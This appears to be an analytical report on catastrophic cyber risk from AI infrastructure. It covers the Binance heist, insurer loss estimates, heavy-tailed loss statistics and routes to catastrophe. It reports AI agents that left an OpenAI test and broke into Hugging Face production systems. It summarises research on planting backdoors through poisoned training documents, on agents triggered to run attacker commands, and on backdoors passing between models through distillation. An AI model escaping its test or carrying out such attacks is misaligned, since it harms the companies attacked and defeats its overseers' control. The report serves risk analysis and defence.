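Reports that more than $6 billion was stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 are well supported. Binance puts the amount at about $6.34 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026). Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, independently estimated $5.9 billion at prices at the time, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026). TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* gives $6.7 billion, but the FBI statement it quotes gives only "more than $6 billion".

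The FBI blames the North Korean group TraderTraitor, and two tracing firms reached the same conclusion. North Korea denies it.

The final loss will be smaller than the amount stolen. Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). If it recovers all of that, the loss will be about $3.5 billion. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets, which shifts the loss from customers to Binance but does not reduce it.

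AI tools appear twice in Binance's account. In June an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed tampered software. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names. In September they tricked another employee into running malicious code as part of a fake job interview. On 20 October they used the second employee's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines, one of which had the permission needed for the theft.

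The attackers took the money through Binance's system for approving transactions, so this was not an attack on AI infrastructure in the sense used here. But it shows that an AI tool with wide access inside a company can help an intruder reach something far more valuable than the tool itself.

### The losses side by side

| Incident | Cause | Who or what was affected | Duration | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
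| NotPetya, 2017 | Destructive software in a tax program's update | Companies in at least 65 countries | Days to weeks for recovery | About $10 billion |
| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | Intruders opened circuit breakers | About 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | Not known |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Ransomware | Hospitals and pharmacies; data on about 190 million people | Weeks, longer for some services | $1.6 billion forecast; about $3.1 billion by the owner's later count |
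| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | About 8.5 million computers | Days | $1.7 billion or $5.4 billion |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Criminal intrusion | Over 5,000 organisations | Five weeks without production | About $2.5 billion; Category 3 |
| Binance, 2026 | Theft by a North Korean group, according to the FBI | One company; customers could not withdraw money | About three days before withdrawals began to reopen | $6.3 billion stolen; $2.85 billion frozen |
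| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents that had left an OpenAI test | 41 production workers; five customer datasets | About two and a half days | Not known |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Malicious releases | Over 119,000 downloads | About two and a half hours on PyPI | Not known |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Malicious release | About 49,000 downloads, plus Docker images | 104 minutes on PyPI | Not known |
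| Fireworks, October 2026 | Stolen credentials, then a breach at a cloud provider | 149,346 people notified by Uber, plus other customers | Two breaches in three weeks | Not known |
| LLMjacking, worst cases | Stolen access to AI models | Single organisations | Hours or longer | About $1 million each |
| Ray clusters, from 2023 | Clusters open to the internet | Hundreds of clusters in the first campaign | Months | Not known |
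| ByteDance, 2024 | Insider sabotage | At least one research project | Ten days to four and a half months, disputed | $1.1 million claimed; about $70,000 awarded |
| Google's documents, 2022 to 2023 | Insider theft | One company | About 18 months | Over $189,000 in restitution |
| Llama and Mistral leaks, 2023 and 2024 | People with authorised copies, apparently | Two models | Permanent | Not known |

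Most of the incidents outside AI are in the table because they were expensive, so the table can't show that AI infrastructure is safer than hospitals or factories. The Ukrainian attack is included because it is one of the best-known attacks on physical infrastructure, but it lasted only a few hours and may have cost much less than the others.

### What made the large losses large

NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update hit thousands of organisations at once through software they already trusted. AI infrastructure can spread harm the same way, as the malicious LiteLLM releases did.

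NotPetya also destroyed what it reached. A company that loses its data and computers can't do business until it has rebuilt them, so its losses grow every day. The intruders in the AI cases mostly copied data. A company can keep trading while it replaces copied keys, so the immediate loss is small. The Binance theft was different because the owner no longer had the stolen cryptocurrency, as it would have had copied model weights.

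Most of the damage from the Jaguar Land Rover hack came from halted production. Suppliers were left with parts they couldn't sell and wages to pay, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre counts these supply-chain losses (Infosecurity Magazine, *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*). An outage at an AI host would not yet cause directly equivalent losses, because most of the host's customers are software companies whose users can often wait a day or do the work themselves.

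CyberCube and Cyence, which model cyber disasters for insurers, took a similar view in 2025. They told the insurance broker Guy Carpenter that AI was not yet a single point of failure, meaning a shared technology whose failure would disrupt a large share of companies. According to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, they thought that too few companies depended on AI, or that too little of those companies' revenue depended on it. Their agreement is useful evidence because the two firms often disagree. But companies have since begun to rely more on AI agents that act for them, which would make an outage harder to work around.

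### How quickly users can switch models

Change Healthcare's customers had trouble because moving to another payment processor took weeks. If AI users could switch suppliers in minutes, even a long outage at one host would cause them little loss.

Notion's response to the Fireworks breach is some of the best recent evidence that a well-prepared customer could leave a host within a day and lose only part of its service. Notion suspended one feature, Insights, when it disconnected from Fireworks, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, but its AI assistant did not depend on Fireworks alone.

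Switching providers is easiest for a customer that uses an open model, because several hosts run the same one. It is harder for a customer with its own tuned model, because it needs a copy of the weights stored elsewhere. A closed model is available only from its developer and perhaps a few large cloud companies. If all of them fail, the customer has to use a different model. A package such as LiteLLM makes that a small code change, but it adds another supplier that can fail. The new model may also answer the same questions differently, so a bank or hospital would want to test it first.

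Switching to another host may work for one customer but not for all of them on the same day. If a host that handles 30% of all requests goes offline, the remaining hosts, which handle 70%, would need to do 43% more work, and few companies keep that many expensive processors idle. A host with 5% of requests would be much easier to replace, since the others would need to do only about 5% more. Grant Thornton's *Concentration risk in insurance extends beyond critical third parties* advises insurers to test their plans for leaving a supplier by assuming that every other customer leaves at the same time.

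Using several suppliers may also protect less than it seems to. Researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that AI losses can spread even between companies with different providers (Rosanes, 2026, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*). For example, two hosts might rent machines from the same cloud company or run the same flawed model.

### What insurers fear

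The insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system that disrupted businesses worldwide (Lloyd's, 2023). They estimated that it would cost the global economy $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. The mildest of their three versions cost $2.2 trillion (Infosecurity Magazine, *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack*). They gave the scenario a probability of about 3.3%, or once in 30 years (The Record, *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*).

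Insurance would pay for very little of the modelled $3.5 trillion loss. Global cyber insurance premiums totalled about $9.2 billion in 2022, less than 0.3% of that loss, according to Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023).

The scenario concerns payments, but insurers have begun to worry about AI providers for the same reason. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once, according to Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. In November 2025, an outage at a major technology provider shared by many companies cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Even the lower figure is about twice the loss at Jaguar Land Rover,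 though the wide range suggests that nobody has measured the outage's cost well.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI risks, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, ten times the loss from NotPetya. It puts the wider damage in the trillions if insurers withdrew cover, businesses slowed their use of AI and investors left the industry. It also found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI sits in ordinary policies that don't mention AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. AIUC stands to gain customers if people believe its estimate, though the estimate could still be right.

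Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to insure a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The warning is not a forecast, because companies list a wide range of risks in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Underwriters who deal with ordinary claims seem more worried about AI losses outside cyber insurance. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) compared scenarios for four kinds of insurance, including cyber. Underwriters gave the highest rating for potential impact to a scenario in professional indemnity, which covers bad advice and careless work.

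### Johansmeyer's case against cyber catastrophe

Johansmeyer thinks the historical record doesn't support fears on this scale. He searched for every event since 1998 that hit many victims and cost more than $800 million in today's money, and found 24, the latest in 2024. His estimates total about $356 billion over 27 years, or roughly $13 billion a year. Lloyd's scenario alone, at $3.5 trillion once in 30 years, would average about $117 billion a year.

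The events also seem to have become less costly. About 82% of the losses came from 1998 to 2004, mostly from email worms such as MyDoom. Since 2009, no event has reached the average for the whole period, which is $14.8 billion. Even the worst year, 2003, cost less than half as much as natural disasters did in 2024, on the $320 billion figure in his paper. (In a later talk, Johansmeyer (2026), in *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, put the disaster losses at $635.8 billion.)

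His explanation is that people can reverse most cyber damage. He points out in *War on the Rocks* that after Hurricane Ida hit the United States in 2021, repair crews had to reach tens of thousands of places, some blocked by debris. A software company, by contrast, can fix a fault once and send the repair to everybody. He concludes that governments should spend more on quick recovery and less on preparing for a disaster that has not come. CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* similarly argues that after 25 years without a catastrophic cyberattack, people should use the idea of a cyber catastrophe cautiously, if at all.

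The argument is strong against the claim that cyberattacks routinely threaten whole economies, because people would have noticed by now if they did. It is less convincing as a limit on what could happen in the future, partly because of the data.

Johansmeyer acknowledges that many of his figures come from popular articles with no stated method. The four costliest events, all from before 2005, make up 61% of the total, and estimates of their losses vary widely. For eight events, his only source is Mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. If Mi2g exaggerated, the true total is lower, which supports his argument that cyber losses are small. But losses would also have fallen less since then, which would weaken his evidence of a downward trend.

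He also leaves out large losses with a single direct victim, because he wants to study events that hit many victims directly. This excludes the Jaguar Land Rover attack, even though it affected over 5,000 organisations, and it would exclude Binance. The choice is sensible for his purpose, but an estimate of how much one break-in can cost should include these losses. His data also stops before the November 2025 outage. If that outage cost $15 billion, it would be the first event since 2009 to exceed his average.

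Losses from an outage at an AI host are likely to be limited, because engineers can restore the service and customers can use another in the meantime. A theft of model weights can't be reversed in this way, because the owner can't take the weights back. Jess Fung of Guy Carpenter told Actuarial Review about a related case in which ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man had murdered his children, and OpenAI reportedly could block the statement but not erase it. The case harmed one person, so it is weak evidence about a possible catastrophe, but it is an example of AI damage that an update could not fully reverse.

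Both sides have a financial interest in this debate. Lloyd's and AIUC benefit when customers fear large losses. Johansmeyer does some cyber reinsurance broking, and he argues that exaggerated fears keep investors from putting money into that market.

### Heavy-tailed losses

The two sides could agree about every past incident and still disagree about how bad the next one could be, because that depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Losses are called heavy-tailed if very large ones are rare but still common enough to make up most of the total. Wealth is distributed this way. If one person in a room of 100 is a billionaire, that person probably owns more than the other 99 combined. Height is not heavy-tailed, since the tallest person in the room adds little to the average height.

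Suppose that every incident costs at least $10 million, and that the chance that an incident costs more than x dollars is (10 million/x)^*a*. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail. When x is $10 billion, 10 million/x is 1/1,000. If *a* is 0.7, the chance of a loss above $10 billion is 0.001^0.7, or about 0.8%. If *a* is 1.2, it is about 0.025%.

| | *a* = 0.7 | *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all incidents cost less than | $27 million | $18 million |
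| Chance of a loss above $100 million | 20% | 6.3% |
| Chance of a loss above $1 billion | 4% | 0.4% |
| Chance of a loss above $10 billion | 0.8% | 0.025% |
| Average loss, counting anything above $1 trillion as $1 trillion | About $1 billion | About $55 million |

The typical loss is about the same in both columns, but a loss above $10 billion is about 32 times as likely in the first, and the average loss is almost 19 times as high. Without the $1 trillion cap, the average in the first column would be infinite. However many incidents had been recorded, a larger one would eventually raise the average again.

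### Why a short record cannot settle the question

A record of 20 incidents, none costing more than $10 billion, would be only slightly better evidence for the safer case, *a* = 1.2, than for *a* = 0.7. The chance of such a record is 99.5% at *a* = 1.2 and 85% at *a* = 0.7. Even at *a* = 0.7, it would take about 375 incidents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss above $10 billion.

The same problem affects the dispute between Lloyd's and Johansmeyer. If an event like the payments scenario has a 1 in 30 chance of happening each year, the chance of 27 years without one is about 40%. So the absence of such an event since 1998 neither rules out Lloyd's estimate nor supports it, since the record would be the same if the event were impossible.

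Statisticians can also estimate *a* from ordinary losses. A standard method is to divide each loss by the minimum, take the natural logarithms of the results, and divide the number of incidents by their sum. For the seven events since 2009 on Johansmeyer's list, with his $800 million minimum, this gives an *a* of about 1.0. With so few events, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 1.8, a range that includes both columns of the table.

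The estimate also depends on the choice of loss figures. Using $5.4 billion instead of $1.7 billion for the CrowdStrike outage lowers it from about 1.0 to 0.9. Including all 24 events gives about 0.5, a heavier tail than in either column, but that result relies on doubtful loss figures for the early email worms.

More data would narrow the range only if the risk stayed the same while people collected the data. Email worms stopped causing such large losses after 2004, and in 2026 AI agents carried out a large break-in that no person had directed. Past losses may therefore overstate or understate future ones.

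Even a rough estimate isn't possible for AI infrastructure, because the few measured losses are mostly court awards, legal claims and cloud bills. An insurer setting premiums today could justify using either column of the table, and premiums based on the first column would be almost 19 times as high as those based on the second.

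## How an incident could reach catastrophic scale

Past losses aren't enough to determine how likely a catastrophe is, because the record is short and the risk keeps changing. Another approach is to list the steps that would have to happen for an incident to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Some of these steps have happened in real attacks, researchers have shown others only in tests, and the rest are conjecture.

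| Route | Has happened | Shown only in tests | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive package or model | Malicious releases of popular AI packages; a destructive update outside AI | A backdoored agent issuing an attacker's command | An AI package or model that wipes systems at thousands of organisations |
| Backdoor planted in training | Outsiders' text entering training data | Planting a backdoor with a few hundred documents; passing one on to a later model | Many systems with the same backdoor failing together |
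| Stolen frontier weights | Leaks of less guarded models; AI agents breaking into a real company | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems | A thief using the model to cause mass harm |
| Failure at a provider | Breaches and costly outages | Access that would let an intruder alter answers | Essential services stopping, or acting on false answers, until people die |

Nobody is known to have completed any of these routes through AI infrastructure.

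### A package that destroys instead of stealing

An attacker would first need access to publish a popular package. Attackers gained it for LiteLLM twice in 2026 and for Microsoft's agent-framework once. Many organisations would then have to install the malicious release before anyone removed it. This happened in March, when PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM releases.

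Next, the code would have to destroy data. The LiteLLM releases only stole credentials, but the malware in Tensorlake's package could wipe a victim's home directory, and TeamPCP used a wiper against systems in Iran. Outside AI, NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage through a tampered update, so this kind of attack has passed the financial threshold once.

It is still conjecture that destructive code in an AI package would reach machines whose loss costs that much. LiteLLM typically runs on programmers' computers, build systems and gateways. If an attacker wiped these machines, a hospital would lose its chatbot but could go on treating patients. NotPetya was so expensive because it spread from the computers that ran the tax program to the rest of each company's network. The code in an AI package would have to spread similarly, perhaps by using cloud credentials it found.

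A destructive release that cost 1,000 companies an average of $1 million each would cause $1 billion in losses. The archive from the March attack listed 2,488 corporate domains, so 1,000 victims is plausible, though many of those domains may not belong to victims. A wiped build server would probably cost a company less than $1 million, while a lost customer database would probably cost more.

Destruction is much easier to notice than theft. Code that wiped machines immediately would probably set off an alarm within minutes and limit its own spread. If it delayed the wiping, it would reach more machines, but scanners and researchers would have longer to find it.

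A tampered model does harm less directly than a tampered package, because a model only produces output. It can destroy something only if a program, such as an AI agent, acts on that output. For the damage to be widespread, an attacker would have to replace a popular model without anyone noticing the changed fingerprint, and agents in many organisations would have to run the new copy with permission to delete things.

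A backup that the infected machine's own credentials can't delete would break this chain. Waiting three days before installing new releases would stop most attacks earlier, but not those in which the malicious code stays hidden for longer. The backup would still work against those, though restoring thousands of machines would take time.

### 250 poisoned documents

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anybody can publish. An attacker may therefore be able to plant a backdoor in a model without breaking into a training cluster.

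*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the share of the training text that the attacker controls. Earlier studies had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text and the attacker would have to poison more of it. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research institute.

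The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They used more text for larger models, as developers do in practice. Into each model's training text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each of which paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. A model that learned this backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

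At every model size, the attack worked with 250 documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of the text, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Whether this worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

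A model that produces gibberish is only a nuisance. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested was also small by 2026 standards, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor could survive further training and cause a more harmful behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text that was at most 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would let an attacker run any program on the user's machine.

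The backdoor survived. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a victim's own files, the largest agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. With an odd trigger that the attacker would have to smuggle in, it did so on 10.5% of them. The attack succeeded more often on larger models. The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

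Counting one success in 32 attempts as a pass makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying. But a score of 92.7% is possible even if only about 8% of single attempts succeed. That success rate would be enough to break into a company eventually, but much less useful to an attacker who wanted many systems to fail at once.

A backdoor that produces the harmful command also seems to require more poisoned text than one that produces gibberish. At the lowest poisoning rate Hu and colleagues tried, the training text contained about 500,000 poisoned tokens, and the attack on the largest model worked only some of the time. The gibberish backdoor in the earlier study worked reliably with slightly fewer, 420,000 tokens in 250 documents.

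Other evidence suggests that clean training can deactivate a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor planted during earlier fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection, but their backdoor barely changed. The results may differ because this data mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The deactivated backdoor seems to have involved such refusals, while the surviving one involved computer commands, which the clean data did not correct.

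### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so it would have to detect any backdoor from the weights or the model's behaviour. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme to develop ways of doing this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results.

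The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion works backward from bad behaviour to find the input that causes it. It was arguably more successful but needs far more computing power.

In at least one important test, backdoor detectors were better at finding strong backdoors than weak ones. The best detectors from four teams made no mistakes on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried them on models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. The test included only 12 models with weak backdoors, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, most detectors lost little accuracy. Still, an attacker who can try many times has a reason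 to plant a weak backdoor.

Removing a backdoor is even harder. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender who has reduced a backdoor's effect can't be sure that none of it remains. They also found that clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors, which causes false alarms. The programme covered no models above about 7 billion parameters, so it provides little direct evidence about frontier models.

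A Microsoft scanner did well on somewhat larger models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found 36 of 41 backdoored models of up to 14 billion parameters and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, though, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of raising no false alarms. The backdoors tested also produced a fixed output, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

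### How a backdoor passes to later models

Anyone who adapts an open model starts with its weights, including any backdoor in them. Distillation passes a backdoor from the original "teacher" model to the new "student" less reliably.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teacher models with a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger. Student models that learned only from the teacher's text refused such requests about 1% of the time, hardly more than models with no backdoored teacher. Other students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. With ordinary written prompts, these students refused 57.5% of triggered requests on average and 85.5% in the worst case, though their training included no examples of the backdoor.

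This evidence suggests that a competitor who secretly distils a commercial model is unlikely to copy a backdoor, because they usually see only the model's text. A developer distilling its own large model into a smaller one also has the probabilities the large model gives every possible next token, so a backdoor in a company's biggest model could end up in its smaller products, which may have many more users.

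*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing backdoors do not reliably survive distillation, even when the student model is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. It also reports that an attacker who can guess which data the developer will use can build a backdoor that does. Filtering out malicious answers may not help much. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026), researchers removed them from the training of models that handle images, and the backdoor still worked 78% to 99.7% of the time.

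A student model's backdoor may also come from poisoned training data rather than from its teacher. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) compared students of a backdoored teacher with models that had learned from the same poisoned data without that teacher. In two of three model families, the teacher added little. A developer who replaced a suspect teacher but kept the data might therefore get the same backdoor again.

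A catastrophe would require many systems with the same backdoor to be in control of something dangerous, and someone to trigger them before the owners could react. Reese and colleagues warn that a hidden backdoor in a system used for energy production could cause "catastrophic power outages". They did not test this, and their scenario assumes operators would let a model control equipment without an independent safety system.

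Since nobody can promise to find or remove every backdoor, the most useful measure is an outside control on what the model can do. An ordinary program could block the model from shutting down a generator or deleting a database until a person approves. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission rules for AI agents as their third most important priority. These rules slow agents down, and they offer little protection if staff approve every request out of habit.

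### Stolen weights and the hardware to run them

A thief who wanted to use a frontier model as a weapon would first need the whole weights file. No one has publicly confirmed such a theft, although two less closely guarded models leaked in 2023 and 2024.

A thief could probably run the model without much difficulty. A one-terabyte model would fit on 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the thief might use 16 to leave room for the calculations. At $3 an hour per processor, 16 would cost $1,152 a day, or about $420,000 a year. A criminal group could pay that, or use somebody else's cluster.

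This is a minimum. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, and hundreds of agents working at once would need more processors. The thief would also need software that fits the model's design, which might be hard to write without the developer's own code.

Next, the model must be dangerous without its safeguards, and developers' own statements on this point became much more worrying in 2026. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for its model Astra, and that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were one level lower, at "High".

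On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. It adds that the model needs "the right tools and access", both of which a thief would have to supply.

OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anyone who stole the model's weights could bypass that restriction. The extra danger from a theft is therefore the difference between what the full model can do and what the thief could already get from a paid account or a free model.

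The evidence on weapons is less clear. Anthropic rates a model CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In 2026 Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

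Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In an outside review of that judgment, MCNAIR urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments. The reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test that Anthropic had introduced since May 2026.

CB-2 is the more alarming category, but an attacker could pass a threshold of 50 casualties without it, because known weapons can kill that many. A model can't supply the materials, the laboratory or the practice. No public case shows a stolen model helping anyone overcome those obstacles, so this part of the chain is conjecture.

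An attacker who has found an unknown flaw still has to use it to reach the critical machines in a power grid or hospital network, and then keep staff from restoring service. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, the attackers reached those machines, but staff restored power by hand within six hours.

### What theft adds when open models catch up

A stolen model gives the thief an advantage only until anyone can download a model with similar abilities. If that takes nine months and the thief needs three to prepare an attack, the advantage lasts for six months after the attack is ready. If open models caught up in three months, the theft would give the thief almost no advantage.

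OpenAI says in its cyber security action plan that advanced cyber capability is unlikely to remain concentrated, and that it wants powerful tools to be widely available to trusted defenders. Open models were already useful for serious security work in July 2026, when Hugging Face used one to investigate its own breach. But a model that is good at reading logs may be much worse at finding unknown flaws, so the time open models take to catch up with the leading closed models can vary widely by skill.

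The delay also helps defenders if they can use a new model to find and fix flaws before anyone with a stolen or open model finds them. The stolen copy then becomes less dangerous every month. This works best for software that updates itself. Hospitals and power companies often run equipment they can't update quickly, and software updates don't protect people from biological weapons.

If everyone would soon have the dangerous ability, theft would matter less, but the world would be no safer. There would also be less reason to spend heavily on protecting a particular set of weights.

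Keeping the file from ever leaving in usable form would break this chain. Encryption helps little if the thief also gets the keys, so hardware matters too. Two kinds in Gekker and colleagues' top ten would help: processors that protect the weights even while the model is running, and tamper-resistant modules to store them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI added encryption, isolated test environments and tighter limits on networks and tools for Astra, and paused any work on the model that did not meet the new requirements.

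### When a provider stops or gives false answers

A failure at an AI provider could become catastrophic if essential services could not operate without it. Providers have already had breaches and outages, but most essential services do not yet depend on them to that degree. That dependence would grow through thousands of separate decisions by hospitals, banks and utilities that may not know they all use the same supplier.

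An outage at Fireworks would cost $1 billion if its roughly 10,000 customers lost an average of $100,000 each. Losses that large are plausible in a long outage at a host whose customers are large businesses, but Notion left Fireworks quickly, which suggests that many customers would limit their losses by switching. Switching would be harder during an outage at a developer whose model nobody else is allowed to run.

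False answers could hurt more people than an outage because they can go unnoticed. Suppose hospitals use a model to check a million prescriptions a day, and an intruder changes it so that it approves a dangerous dose once in every 10,000. If staff catch 95% of the 100 dangerous approvals each day, five patients a day are still at risk, and the total passes 50 on the eleventh day. If the hospitals discovered the problem on the second day, the total would be about 10.

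Researchers found that the shared network at Replicate would have let an intruder manipulate AI models' answers, though there is no sign that anyone used it to harm people. It is conjecture that an intruder could change a model's advice on doses subtly enough to go unnoticed for days in a hospital, where pharmacists and older software also check doses.

A fallback that works without the provider would keep an outage from reaching catastrophic scale, provided the service has tested it under full load. To detect false answers, a hospital could regularly ask the model questions to which the hospital already knows the answers. This would catch a model that had become generally unreliable, but a model with a backdoor triggered only by certain patients' records could pass every time, so the hospital would also need a separate check on any answer that could kill someone if wrong.

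### Four steps at 30%

Chains like these can seem reassuring because every extra step makes the whole less likely. If a catastrophe needs four independent steps, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

Now suppose that success at the first two steps raises the chance of each remaining step to 80%. The overall chance becomes 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 5.8%, about seven times as high. All these numbers are invented to show the effect of dependence and are not estimates for any of the four routes.

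This kind of dependence is realistic. An attacker skilled enough to steal a frontier model is more likely than an average criminal to know how to run it and what to attack. At Hugging Face, the credentials the agents found on one machine helped them reach the next.

Early success can also make later steps harder, because it may alert the defenders. This happened to some extent with the LiteLLM releases, where the number of downloads made discovery more likely and discovery led to removal. If the chance of success at each of the last two steps fell to 10%, the chance of completing the whole chain would be 0.09%.

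More attempts also raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If 20 independent attempts each have a 0.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 15%. If each has a 5.8% chance, it is about 70%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since a defence that stops one attacker often stops the next.

### Whether catastrophe is plausible or remote

OpenAI has an unusually direct reason to think the risk is growing, because its own models broke into another company in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites that incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of this. The post treats the two as separate developments, and Astra took no part in the attack. The models that did had a lower cyber rating and a narrow aim, yet they got high-level access to a real company. A hostile state with a stolen copy of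 a stronger model might have broader aims.

Access alone may not be enough to cause a catastrophe. The agents reached a software company that could rebuild its machines, and a power station has physical safeguards and staff who can operate it by hand. OpenAI also sells the models whose power it describes, so it may have a reason to exaggerate. The "growing" risk could also be growing from a very low level. But the company delayed some of its own work because of this assessment, so the assessment is hard to dismiss as advertising.

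Johansmeyer, the best-known skeptic cited here, doubts that an incident would reach catastrophic scale, mainly because he thinks people can reverse most cyber damage. CyberCube and Cyence's 2025 assessment that too few businesses depended on AI for a catastrophe supports his view, as does the fact that most known attackers wanted money.

These points are much weaker against a threshold of $1 billion, because by Johansmeyer's figures NotPetya, Change Healthcare and the CrowdStrike outage all cost more than that. A destructive AI package could pass that threshold without any new technique, but it would have to combine the reach of the March LiteLLM releases with the code of an ordinary wiper, and enough victims would have to lack good backups.

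His argument from reversibility is stronger for packages and outages than for stolen weights and backdoors, which nobody can reliably undo. But those two routes to catastrophe are also the most conjectural, especially if the harm is deaths rather than financial loss. A model would have to help people do something in the physical world that most who tried have failed to do, or operators would have to let a model control dangerous equipment without a separate safeguard.
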